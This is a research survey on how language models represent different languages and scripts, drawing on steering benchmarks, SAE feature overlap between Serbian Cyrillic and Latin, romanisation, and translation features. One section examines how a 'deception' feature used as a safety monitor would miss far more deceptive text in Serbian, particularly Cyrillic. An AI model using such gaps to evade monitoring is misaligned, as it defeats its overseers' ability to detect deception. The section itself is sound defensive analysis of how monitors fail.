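Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that directly control its output language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares several such methods, including one by Tang and colleagues that selects individual neurons. Tang and colleagues' method measures how often each neuron is active in each language and calculates the entropy across languages, much like the multilingual score above. A neuron that is active mainly on German text has low entropy and counts as specific to German. To make the model write German, the researcher raises the activation of these neurons towards its usual level on German text, and can also switch off the neurons for other languages.

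A simpler method uses the residual stream rather than individual neurons. It averages the stream over 10 million tokens in each language, subtracts the source language's average from the target language's, and adds the resulting direction while the model runs.

The benchmark tests these methods with 70 open questions in 32 languages. Whatever the language of the question, the answer must be relevant and in the target language. A classifier identifies the answer's language, and another language model judges its relevance. The final score is the harmonic mean of the language and relevance scores, so a method can't score well by giving irrelevant answers in the target language. If every answer is in the target language but relevance is only 50%, the final score is 67%.

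| Method | Average score in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Difference between language averages | 84.5% |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1% |
| Instruction in English to use the target language | 67.7% |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3% |
| Difference between averages of SAE features | 42.3% |

Adding a single direction to the residual stream can change the language of a whole answer while usually keeping it on topic. We would expect this if language and content were largely separate parts of the residual stream, but it doesn't show whether the content part leans towards English.

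The averages also hide large failures. The best method scored 8.5% for Tibetan, 15.6% for Maltese and 32.9% for Georgian, while an instruction in English scored 33.5%, 68.7% and 80.3% for the same languages. Since the model could follow the instruction for Georgian, the failures don't mean it lacks an internal representation of the language. The difference between averages may be a poor estimate of that representation. Likewise, the low score for SAE features may be due to the particular SAEs used.

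In Llama 3.1 8B, the structure specific to each language was concentrated in roughly the second half of the layers, and related languages had similar directions. A "language-specific" neuron might also respond to something that merely accompanies the language, such as its script.

Errors in ordinary use also suggest that language and content are partly separate. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a 2026 conference paper, studies cases where a model unexpectedly switches language mid-answer. It identifies small groups of neurons that help track the intended language, and describes two interacting processes, one that maintains this language and one that represents meaning. Their interaction is a reason not to treat them as completely independent modules.

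### What each account still has to explain

Three findings complicate the claim that models work in English. A model trained without English still has middle layers shared across languages, Aya shows an English equivalent for only 41% of its Mandarin words, and grammatical words mostly bypass English.

A completely neutral concept space wouldn't fully explain the results either. If the space were neutral, we wouldn't expect English vectors to steer Dutch or Mandarin text better than vectors from those languages, unless the English vectors were more accurate. We also wouldn't expect Haiku's shared features to connect more directly to English words than to words in other languages.

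A shared space that leans towards the dominant training language fits more of the evidence than either account. Wendler and colleagues originally proposed this, and their view is closer to that of Schut and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest, since both groups hold that English shapes the representation. But "leaning" is vague enough to fit almost any result unless researchers say how strong the effect should be and what it would change. The evidence also comes mainly from one small production model and from open models that, apart from Mixtral, have at most 70 billion parameters.

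Distinctions that a single English word merges could provide a sharper test. German distinguishes *Wand*, the wall of a room, from *Mauer*, a wall of brick or stone, and Spanish similarly distinguishes *pared* from *muro*. English uses "wall" for both kinds. A researcher could patch the representation of *Wand* or *Mauer* into a prompt that asks for the Spanish word and contains no other clue to the answer. A model that goes through the English word would choose between *pared* and *muro* no better than it does when given "wall". If it consistently chose the right one, its middle layers must have kept a distinction that the English word does not make.

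## Serbian in two scripts, and the labels given to features

French and Chinese sentences about the same thing differ in vocabulary, grammar, script and tokenization, so if a model represents them differently, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. Serbian speakers write the same language in two alphabets, so researchers can change the script while keeping almost everything else the same.

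- Latin: *Ona danas govori srpski.*
- Cyrillic: Она данас говори српски.

Both lines mean "She is speaking Serbian today." Each Cyrillic letter always becomes the same Latin letter or pair of letters (њ becomes *nj*), so a short program can convert a text without changing its words or their order. The tokens do change, because even letters that look identical, such as the "a" in *danas*, have different character codes in the two alphabets. The full stop is an exception, since it is the same character in both.

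### The same sentence in both alphabets

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026) uses Serbian to test whether SAE features respond to meaning or to spelling. The test set has 30 groups of three short sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each sentence appears in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Google Translate produced the Cyrillic versions, a program converted them to Latin letters, and a language model checked the translations.

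Karne ran the sentences through five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At three or four layers of each model, an SAE turned the residual stream at the final token into a list of active features. The scores below are Jaccard indices, averaged over all models and layers.

| Sentences compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in the two scripts | 0.58 |
| Serbian original and paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 |
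| Original in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

A model's training data might include the same news article in both alphabets, and the model could have learned to link the two copies. The data is much less likely to include an article in one alphabet and a rewording of it in the other. Such reworded pairs still scored 0.47, well above unrelated sentences, which helps to rule out linked copies as the explanation.

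The averages hide a large difference between small and large models.

| Size of Gemma 3 | Same sentence, two scripts | Unrelated sentences, two scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a sentence scored only 0.08 higher for similarity than two unrelated sentences. This gap grew to 0.44 with model size, and more than half of the growth came from unrelated sentences scoring lower. Larger models therefore seem to distinguish content better, as well as treating the two scripts more alike. Each model has its own SAEs, so differences between the SAEs could explain some of the trend.

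Karne also concludes that changing the script disturbs the features less than rewording does. This holds for the three largest models, but the result is reversed in the 270M model, where a Serbian paraphrase in the same script scored about 0.6 and the identical sentence in the other script scored 0.50.

### Changing script, wording and language separately

Thirty sentences that no native speaker has checked are weak evidence for general claims. Karne's second study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, followed in June and used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations of news, educational and travel texts. It added Russian, and native speakers checked the paraphrases in all three languages. They corrected 29% of the Serbian paraphrases and 4% of the English, which suggests the check was necessary.

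The main model was Gemma 3 27B, this time with an SAE at every layer. Most comparisons changed one property of a text and kept the others fixed.

| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
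| Everything, including meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

At layer 31, for example, a text activated about 22 features on average. Two sets of that size share about 19 features at a score of 0.73, about 12 at 0.39 and about 5 at 0.13. So roughly half of a sentence's active features stayed active when it was translated into another language, another script and other words.

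The ranking needs some care because each property was tested in only one language or pair of languages. The figure for wording comes from English and the one for script from Serbian. The March study avoids this mismatch because it also compared Serbian paraphrases. In its 27B model, rewording again had a larger effect than changing the script (about 0.50 against 0.65). The figure for language comes from two Slavic languages with many related words, so it probably understates the effect of switching from Serbian to, say, Chinese.

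Overlap also varied across layers. Overlap between the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, in line with the earlier evidence for shared middle layers. Overlap between the two Serbian alphabets stayed high until a sharp drop near the output, where the model has to produce tokens from one alphabet.

### Why the two studies give different numbers

Comparing a Serbian sentence written in two alphabets gave a score of 0.58 in March and 0.73 in June. The scores differ partly because the March figure is an average over five models. The March score for the 27B model alone was 0.65.

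Most of the rest probably comes from the SAEs. Those in the March study had 65,536 features and those in the June study had 16,384. When Karne repeated the June comparisons with a wider SAE of about 262,000 features, all the scores fell but their order stayed the same. A wider SAE can split one broad feature into several narrow ones, and two versions of a sentence may then activate different narrow features. The two studies also used different SAE sparsity levels, layers and sentence lengths.

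If the difference comes from the SAE, comparisons that don't involve Serbian should also differ between the studies, and they do. English paraphrases in the 27B model scored 0.48 in March and 0.63 in June. In Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from another source, the two Serbian alphabets scored only 0.48, although this was again the highest overlap of any comparison. So no single figure describes how much of a model's representation stays the same when the script changes, and a score of 0.73 from one SAE can't be compared with 0.48 from another.

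### What the final token contributes

Both studies measure the model's state only at the last token. In a written sentence that token is often a full stop, which is the same in both Serbian alphabets. Features that respond to full stops or sentence endings would be active in both versions, whatever the sentence meant. The two versions therefore often share the token at which the measurement was made, although Karne stresses in the March study that the two scripts have no tokens in common.

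Shared punctuation could inflate every score. The comparison with unrelated sentences corrects for most of this, because those sentences usually end in a full stop too. Suppose each text activates 22 features, 4 of which respond only to the full stop. A translation shares 12 features with the original (12/32, or 0.38) and an unrelated sentence shares 5 (5/39, or 0.13). Without the 4 punctuation features, the scores would be 8/28 (0.29) and 1/35 (0.03). Both scores fall, but the difference between them hardly changes. Punctuation may well explain some of the 0.39 in the June study, but not why that score is three times the baseline.

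For the baseline, Karne chose unrelated sentences of similar length but didn't match their final punctuation. If a sentence ends in a quotation mark, its translation normally does too, while its unrelated partner probably ends in a full stop, so the sentence shares extra features with its translation that it doesn't share with the partner. The effect is probably small, because most sentences end in the same way. Matching the partners on their last token would remove it.

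The overlap between English and Russian drops over the first layer or two before it starts to climb, which may reflect punctuation. One would expect this pattern if the first layers mostly represented the token itself and later ones added information from the rest of the sentence.

In the June study, averaging over all the tokens instead of reading only the last one gave the same order of script, wording, language and meaning, but the scores were erratic from layer to layer and did not separate cleanly from their baselines. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text was worse, since nearly every comparison scored close to 1. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but the clear separation from unrelated sentences depends on reading the last token.

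Differences in token count are a smaller worry. Gemma's tokeniser uses about 2.3 tokens per word for Serbian Cyrillic and 2.0 for Serbian Latin, but sentences with a bigger difference in token count between the two scripts had only slightly lower overlap. This difference accounted for about 3% of the variation in overlap.

### Romanised text

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to have found the opposite of the Serbian result. They converted text in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian, Korean and Chinese, into Latin letters (romanisation). Then they looked for neurons and SAE features associated with particular languages in four Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters.

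The units associated with a language in its own script were mostly different from those associated with its romanised form, with overlap typically below 0.3. Romanised text also shared almost no such units with English, so the models did not simply process Hindi in Latin letters as a variant of English. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect, leaving an overlap of about 0.6. Verma and colleagues conclude that script is a main barrier between languages inside the model.

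Much of the conflict arises because the two studies counted different features. Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence. Verma and colleagues counted only units that are much more active in some languages than in others. Their SAE features also had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language. A feature for airports would fail that test unless nearly every example in some language mentioned airports. The method therefore finds features that mark a text as Hindi, for example, but leaves out almost all features that represent what the text is about.

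The two measures can give very different results. In an invented example, a Hindi sentence activates 22 features: 20 for its content and grammar, and 2 language markers that respond to Hindi in its own script. The romanised version activates the same 20 features but 2 different language markers. The overlap is 20/24, or 0.83, across all the features, but 0 across the language markers alone.

The markers help determine which language the model writes in. Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons associated with Hindi only in its native script with those neurons' averages on English text. Llama 3.2 1B then often switched from Hindi to English. Doing the same to neurons associated with both forms of Hindi raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, by only about 5%. In Gemma 2 2B, however, replacing the shared neurons' activations more than doubled perplexity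 on Hindi. This suggests that script-specific neurons are not equally separate from the rest in every model.

### Whether romanised words keep their meaning

If content features survive romanisation, a concept taken from a romanised word should work as well as one taken from the native spelling. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RomanLens*, using the patching method that Dumas and colleagues had used for translation. They took the concept from a prompt in which Gemma 2 9B translates a Hindi word into Italian and patched it into a prompt that translates a different word from Malayalam. If the patch carries the meaning, the model should answer with the Italian translation of the Hindi word.

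Patching worked about equally well whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari, its usual script, or in Latin letters. The probability of the patched concept changed across the layers in almost the same way for both scripts. Script also made little difference when the concept was averaged over several Indian languages, all in native script or all romanised.

This is causal evidence, which neither Serbian study provides. But the words were simple, and each prompt contained five worked examples that could have helped the model recognise the spelling. Romanised newspaper text would be a harder test.

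Saji and colleagues also saw traces of romanisation when the input was in neither form. They applied the logit lens to Llama 2 7B as it translated French *porte* ("door") into Hindi दरवाज़ा, which romanises as *darwaza*. Some late layers showed fragments such as "aza" before the Hindi letters appeared. In Gemma 2 9B, they found such fragments in six of seven languages, all but Chinese. The fragments appeared in up to 1% of cases at a given layer for the first token of a word, and in up to about 20% for the last.

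They interpret romanised forms as a bridge between concepts and native script. The logit lens can't establish this, since a romanised fragment might score well only because it resembles the native one. Removing the romanised forms and checking whether the Hindi output gets worse would test this properly.

### Unfamiliar spelling or a different script

Two explanations remain for why romanised text has its own markers. The model may keep scripts apart by default, or it may have seen too little romanised text to connect it with the native form. The Serbian evidence can't fully distinguish between these, but it shows that changing script need not disturb most features when people regularly write in both scripts.

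Romanised text is a different case, especially when software produces it. Verma and colleagues used a standard program that applies fixed rules. Such rules turn फूल, the Hindi word for "flower", into something like *phūla*. Hindi speakers tend to type *phool*, which is the spelling in the prompts printed by Saji and colleagues. A model trained on plenty of Hindi in Latin letters may still have seen few spellings like *phūla*.

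Verma and colleagues reply that their larger models understand romanised text, so lack of practice can't be the cause. As evidence, they score the models' translations into English by their similarity to a human translation. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B in six of the languages.

| Language | From native script | From romanised text |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.79 | 0.69 |
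| Hindi | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The reply works for Russian, because the model reads romanised Russian nearly as well as Cyrillic, and Verma and colleagues report that the two forms still have largely separate markers. The same figures count against the reply for Japanese, because the model translates romanised Japanese so badly that it has evidently not learned the spelling. A further problem with Chinese is that many characters with different meanings have the same romanised form, particularly without tone marks, so the conversion loses information that the Serbian one keeps.

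*RomanSetu* (2024) reports that prompting and further training with romanised text extended models trained mainly on English to other languages. If romanised and native-script text activate different features because the romanised spelling is unfamiliar, the overlap between those features should rise as such training makes the spelling familiar.

Both explanations probably hold in part. The Russian result suggests that a script has its own markers even when the model processes it well, and the Serbian result suggests that most other features are shared between familiar scripts. Researchers could test this by exchanging the methods. The selection used by Verma and colleagues should find separate markers for the two Serbian alphabets, and a count of all active features should show high overlap between native and romanised Russian.

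### How a feature gets its label

Even when the overlap is high, some features are not shared, which matters to anyone who relies on a particular one. An SAE has thousands of features, too many to inspect by hand, so most researchers look them up in a directory such as the public website Neuronpedia. A language model writes the directory's labels, such as "Olympic athletes" or "musical instruments", from the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so a label may be wrong for languages missing from those texts.

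*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tested labels at four layers of Gemma 3 27B. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, since these probably respond to something in the meaning. A language model then discarded labels about spelling, grammar or a particular language. This left about 1,100 to 2,200 feature-sentence pairs at each layer.

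For every pair, Karne checked whether the feature was also active on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate for a version is:

miss rate = pairs in which the feature is inactive on that version / all pairs

Suppose 200 pairs pass the selection. If the feature is inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version in 50 of them, the miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic is 25%. In one real case, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Conversely, a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" was inactive only on the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases.

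| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1%, about four times the English rate. This was the largest gap for this model; at layer 16, the Serbian rate was only 1.4 times the English rate. Smaller models can be worse: in the last layer tested in Gemma 3 1B, the features missed Serbian in 54% of cases and English in 6%.

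The two alphabets scored about the same at layer 16, but their scores diverged in deeper layers. The difference at layer 53 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.23 to 1.48. It can't come from the meaning or wording either, because these are identical in both alphabets.

Karne suggests that the amount of training text is responsible for the differences in miss rates. English makes up about 40% to 45% of the pages in a large public web crawl, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. By one 2016 estimate, about 70% of online Serbian is in Latin script. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but four versions of a text are too few to establish a cause, and Gemma's training data may have different proportions. The differences could also come from the SAE, if its own training data included little Serbian Cyrillic.

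### How to read the miss rates

The comparison between Serbian and English favours English. Karne tested only features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The English paraphrase and the Russian original are rewordings of those texts, so the chosen features are especially likely to be active on them too. Karne used no Serbian text to choose the features. Had Karne chosen them by their activity in Serbian, English would probably have had more misses. Karne therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper bound, and this applies to the factor of four.

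The ratio between the two Serbian alphabets, 1.35, is smaller but more trustworthy because it does not have this problem. Neither Serbian version affected the selection, and the two texts that did were in different scripts, one Latin and one Cyrillic.

A miss also doesn't always mean the label was wrong. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic one. Going by the label, the feature should have been inactive on the English version too.

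The miss rate therefore measures how consistently a feature responds to one sentence in several forms, more than whether the label is true. Filtering for content made little difference to the ratio between the alphabets, and labels from a second language model led to almost the same ratios. We would expect both results if the ratio depended on the features and not on their descriptions. To test directly whether the labels are true, one would first check that each sentence contains the labelled concept, and then compare the languages on those sentences alone.

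Reading only the final token can affect the results here too. A feature for airports may be active on the Serbian word for "airport" but inactive by the full stop, and the study would count that as a miss. Another feature with a similar meaning may also be active instead, which would make the airport feature unreliable without implying that the model lost the concept.

### Relying on a feature labelled "deception"

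A company might find a feature labelled "deception" and raise an alarm whenever it is active while the model writes an answer. Karne uses such a feature as an example but did not test one, so its actual miss rate is unknown. If it behaved like the average feature at layer 53, it would miss about 73 of 1,000 deceptive passages in English, 256 in Serbian Latin and 346 in Serbian Cyrillic. Converting the Serbian passages from Latin to Cyrillic would therefore add about 90 misses per 1,000, even though the words stay the same.

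These figures are only illustrative because of how the study selected features and where it read them. A practical monitor would normally check every token, which should reduce misses but would also give the feature more chances to be active on harmless text. Such false alarms are a concern because, in the hand check, many features were active on English and Russian sentences that did not contain the labelled concept.

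If the alarm goes off less often in Serbian, the model may be more honest in Serbian, or the feature may not work there, so it would be dangerous to take the lower rate as reassurance. The company can't tell which explanation is right from the feature's label or from more testing in English. To measure both misses and false alarms, it would need honest and deceptive passages in each language and script that its users write. Testing the same deceptive passage in both Serbian alphabets would be particularly easy, because a program can produce one version from the other. Any difference between the two results must come from the script.

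Better labels would also help. Karne proposes drawing the examples from several languages and flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. With a description such as "deception, mostly in English", the company would at least know in which languages the alarm needs checking. It would still not know whether the feature helps produce deception, because both Serbian studies measured the activity of features without changing it.

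## Translation features and task vectors in several languages

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether features active in several languages also affect the model's output in each of them. They looked for features that are active whenever a model translates, regardless of the languages, then strengthened or removed each one and scored the translations.

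### The original claim

When asked to translate a text, small chat models often comment on it, continue it, or reply as if the user had asked for advice, instead of translating it. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that control whether Gemma 2 2B starts translating. They used 98 English texts to be translated into Chinese and narrowed 1,004 candidate features to 45.

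Doubling the activation of one of these, feature 2291 in layer 12, cut the share of unfaithful outputs from 19% to 10%. Unfaithful outputs included replies in the wrong language, empty replies and refusals. The same feature also reduced unfaithful outputs when translating into three languages not used in the search, from 31% to 18% for Japanese, from 29% to 16% for Russian and from 42% to 29% for Arabic. The model also began more of its answers with phrases such as "Translation:", which suggests that the feature starts the task and doesn't choose the words.

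Wu and colleagues concluded that such features are independent of language, but in all their tests both the instruction and the source text were in English. A feature that responds only to English instructions, or only to English text to be translated, would have passed the same tests.

### The search in four settings

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B and extended it to a newer model, Gemma 3 4B. They ran it separately in four settings:

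- English to Chinese, with the instruction in English
- Chinese to English, with the instruction in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with the instruction in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with the instruction in English

The third setting contains no English, so a feature that appears in all four settings is unlikely to depend on English. The method's three stages follow those of Wu and colleagues.

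1. *Find features that are often active.* The researchers run the model on 98 texts and read the SAE at three points: just before the source text, at the name of the target language, and at the end of the translation. They keep features that are active in more than 60% of cases and have a high average activation.
2. *Keep features with a consistent effect.* They remove each feature in turn and record how the model's internal vector at the last token changes. A feature passes if a single direction accounts for at least 95% of the variation in these changes.
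3. *Intervene.* On 862 other texts, they either double the feature's activation or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt, let the model write its answer, and score the result.

The second stage gives little evidence of whether a feature matters. Removing an SAE feature always subtracts a multiple of the same direction, so the change is consistent by construction in the feature's own layer. Even if the change stays consistent in later layers, it may be too small to affect the output.

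In Gemma 2, between 42 and 83 features passed the first two stages in each setting, and 22 passed in all four. In Gemma 3, the range was 45 to 206, and the number common to all four was again 22, by coincidence. (The 206 is more than the 150 candidates per setting that the published description of the first stage allows, so the description must leave something out.)

### What a COMET score measures

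Both studies score translations with COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced in *COMET* (2020). COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It takes the source text, the model's translation and a human reference translation as input, and predicts the rating a person would give. Nguyen and colleagues report COMET scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

Even useless answers score well above 0, however. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version of COMET on translation from English into Chinese. A real translation system scored 86, while empty outputs scored 39 and fluent but unrelated Chinese sentences scored 43. Translations into Russian, the wrong language, scored 66. If a feature makes the model translate a text it would otherwise have ignored, the score for that text might therefore rise by 30 or 40 points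 rather than 80.

In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared COMET's rankings of translation systems with human judgements. People agreed with COMET about 80% of the time when two systems' scores differed by 0.56 points, and about 95% of the time when they differed by 1.53. These thresholds give a rough sense of how large a difference matters, though Kocmi and colleagues warn that they don't hold in every situation.

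### One feature out of 22

Doubling a feature that starts translation should raise the COMET score, and removing it should lower the score. In Gemma 2, only feature 5717 in layer 10, written (L10, 5717), had both effects in all four settings. The table compares it with two features that also recurred in all four settings but failed this test. Each figure is a change in COMET points.

| Translation (language of instruction) | (L10, 5717) doubled | (L10, 5717) removed | (L11, 3151) doubled | (L11, 3151) removed | (L25, 348) doubled | (L25, 348) removed |
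|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese (English) | +4.61 | −5.85 | −1.96 | +1.01 | −1.96 | −8.82 |
| Chinese to English (Chinese) | +2.33 | −0.49 | −0.18 | +0.19 | −19.72 | +2.96 |
| Chinese to Japanese (Chinese) | +5.22 | −3.96 | −1.60 | +1.00 | −4.52 | −8.74 |
| Chinese to Japanese (English) | +3.66 | −4.79 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −8.70 | −12.07 |

Feature (L11, 3151) is active whenever the model translates, but if anything it hinders translation. Feature (L25, 348) has a large effect, but in three settings doubling it and removing it both made the translations worse. A researcher who only removed features would have concluded that it was crucial to translation. Most of the other recurring features changed the score by less than a point in either direction.

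An English-only test would have missed how the effects of two more features depend on the direction of translation. When Gemma 2 translated English into Chinese, (L24, 8119) and (L25, 14186) behaved as translation features should. Doubling them raised scores by 1.80 and 1.67 points respectively, and removing them lowered scores by 3.07 and 9.12. Both effects reversed when the model translated Chinese into English. (These two features are exceptions to Nguyen and colleagues' statement that the 21 failed features lack the expected pattern even within a single setting.) Feature (L24, 8119) helped whenever the output was Chinese or Japanese and did harm only when it was English. It may simply favour non-English output, which would fit the earlier evidence that features for the output language are concentrated in the late layers.

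### What the successful feature changes

To check that (L10, 5717) starts the task, Nguyen and colleagues used a program to identify the language of each output. They counted an answer as a non-translation if it was empty, in the wrong language or impossible to classify confidently. Without intervention, Gemma 2 failed to translate 35.6% of the texts from English to Chinese. Doubling the feature reduced this rate to 21.9%, and removing the feature raised it to 52.9%. In one example, the model translated a news report about strikes in Germany into Chinese when the feature was doubled, but summarised it in English when the feature was removed.

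This probably accounts for most of the gain in COMET. The feature rescued about 13.7% of the texts. If each of their scores rose by 35 points, the average would rise by 4.8, close to the 4.61 that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The feature may do little for texts that the model would have translated anyway.

The language check works less well for translation into English. If the model replies to a Chinese text with an English comment, the program counts the reply as a translation because it is in the right language.

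Nguyen and colleagues also doubled the feature while the model summarised articles and picked out names in several languages. The scores barely changed, which they take as evidence that the feature is specific to translation. This evidence is weak because the model was already very bad at these tasks. Its summaries scored between 0.007 and 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Across 23 settings

The researchers then tested the successful feature in 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, including the original four. The languages were English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature (L10, 5717) raised the score in all 23 combinations, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and removing it lowered the score in every one. Five combinations contained no English, but all five were for translation between Chinese and Japanese.

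The effect was largest for English to Russian (+7.46 and −8.93) and smallest for Japanese to Chinese with a Japanese instruction (+1.00 and −0.65). It was also fairly weak in all four settings where the model translated into English. Models tend to answer in English by default, so such a feature may have less effect there.

This is good evidence of causal transfer, because 19 of the settings played no part in choosing the feature. The feature's wide reach is also surprising, since Gemma 2 and its SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Nguyen and colleagues note that other researchers have reported that a direction governing refusal also transfers across languages.

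### A less clear result in Gemma 3

In Gemma 3, Nguyen and colleagues again selected a single feature, (L20, 2456). Doubling it raised the score in the four original settings by 0.59 to 2.23 points, and removing it lowered the score by 3.29 to 4.15. Across all 23 settings, removal significantly lowered the score in 22, and doubling significantly raised it in 19 (the paper's text gives 18, but its table shows 19). In the one setting where removal had no significant effect, translation from Arabic into English with an Arabic instruction, doubling had none either. Gemma 3 translates much better than Gemma 2 without intervention, so it had less room to improve.

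But the feature stands out less than its counterpart in Gemma 2. Six other recurring features also raised the score when doubled and lowered it when removed in all four original settings, though mostly by less than a point. Nguyen and colleagues also scored the translations with chrF++, which counts the characters and words that a translation shares with the reference. Doubling (L20, 2456) slightly lowered the chrF++ score in both Chinese-to-Japanese settings, and in 10 of the 23 settings overall. Three of the six other features had the expected effect on both measures in all four original settings.

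The paper states that (L20, 2456) is still the only feature with the expected pattern under chrF++, but its own figures contradict this. The evidence that Gemma 3 relies on this feature is fairly strong, because removing it usually makes translation worse on either measure. The claim that it is the only such feature is doubtful. Several features may contribute together, and the researchers could have missed a joint effect because they changed only one feature at a time.

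The study's method also differs from the original. Wu and colleagues changed a feature's activation at every step of generation, whereas Nguyen and colleagues changed it only at the end of the prompt. For English to Chinese, the unmodified Gemma 2 scored 73.62 in the first study and 63.33 in the second. Nguyen and colleagues used the same model and adapted the published code, but the 42 features they found in that setting include neither of the two that Wu and colleagues highlighted. Which features are found may therefore depend on details of the method, but this does not affect the main lesson for multilingual research. In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features that met a strict standard of overlap showed causal transfer.

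### Tasks that the model learns from examples

A model can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it should continue with "dirty". Earlier research found that a few attention heads carry information about the task, and that the sum of their outputs, called a function vector, can make the model perform the task in a different prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked in *Causality ≠ Invariance* whether this vector represents the task itself or the task in a particular format.

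The study used seven tasks, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals and translation. Each task came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French, and multiple-choice questions in English. The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

To find the heads for the function vector, they used activation patching. They spoiled a prompt by pairing its answers with unrelated words ("house → cold, eagle → small"), then restored one head's average output from intact prompts:

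effect of head = P(right answer, head restored) − P(right answer, spoiled prompt)

The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

A second kind of vector, the concept vector, comes from heads that represent the task consistently, whether or not they affect the answer. To find these heads, the researchers measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checked how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 for two prompts about the same task and a 0 for two about different tasks. A head scores high if its output for English antonyms resembles its output for French antonyms more than its output for English plurals.

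The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. Their top-five lists shared no heads in any of the four models, and their top-20 lists shared between zero and four. For the same task, function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions. Function vectors were more similar to those for other tasks in the same format than to those for the same task in another format.

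### Steering with function and concept vectors

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed two tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating English into French. In one example, which ended with the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The researchers then added a vector for antonyms to the residual stream. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

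| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, both French for "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts encoded both the antonym relation and an instruction to answer in French. The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model output an opening bracket, as it would before choosing option (a) or (b). In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the answer towards French almost as much as those from French prompts did. Part of the vector therefore seems to represent "a foreign language" in general.

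Function vectors do have some causal effect across languages. Patching a single head from intact French prompts into corrupted English ones raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.41, and patching from English into French raised it by up to 0.22. In each direction, four of the five most effective heads were among the usual function-vector heads, and none were concept-vector heads. Patching from multiple-choice prompts into English open questions raised the probability by up to 0.23, even though the function vectors from these formats are nearly orthogonal. Low similarity between two vectors therefore doesn't rule out causal transfer. Patching from open questions into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability by at most 0.02.

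Concept vectors steered the model more consistently across formats, but their effect was usually smaller than that of a function vector from the matching format. They had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, while function vectors can trigger a task that the prompt doesn't suggest.

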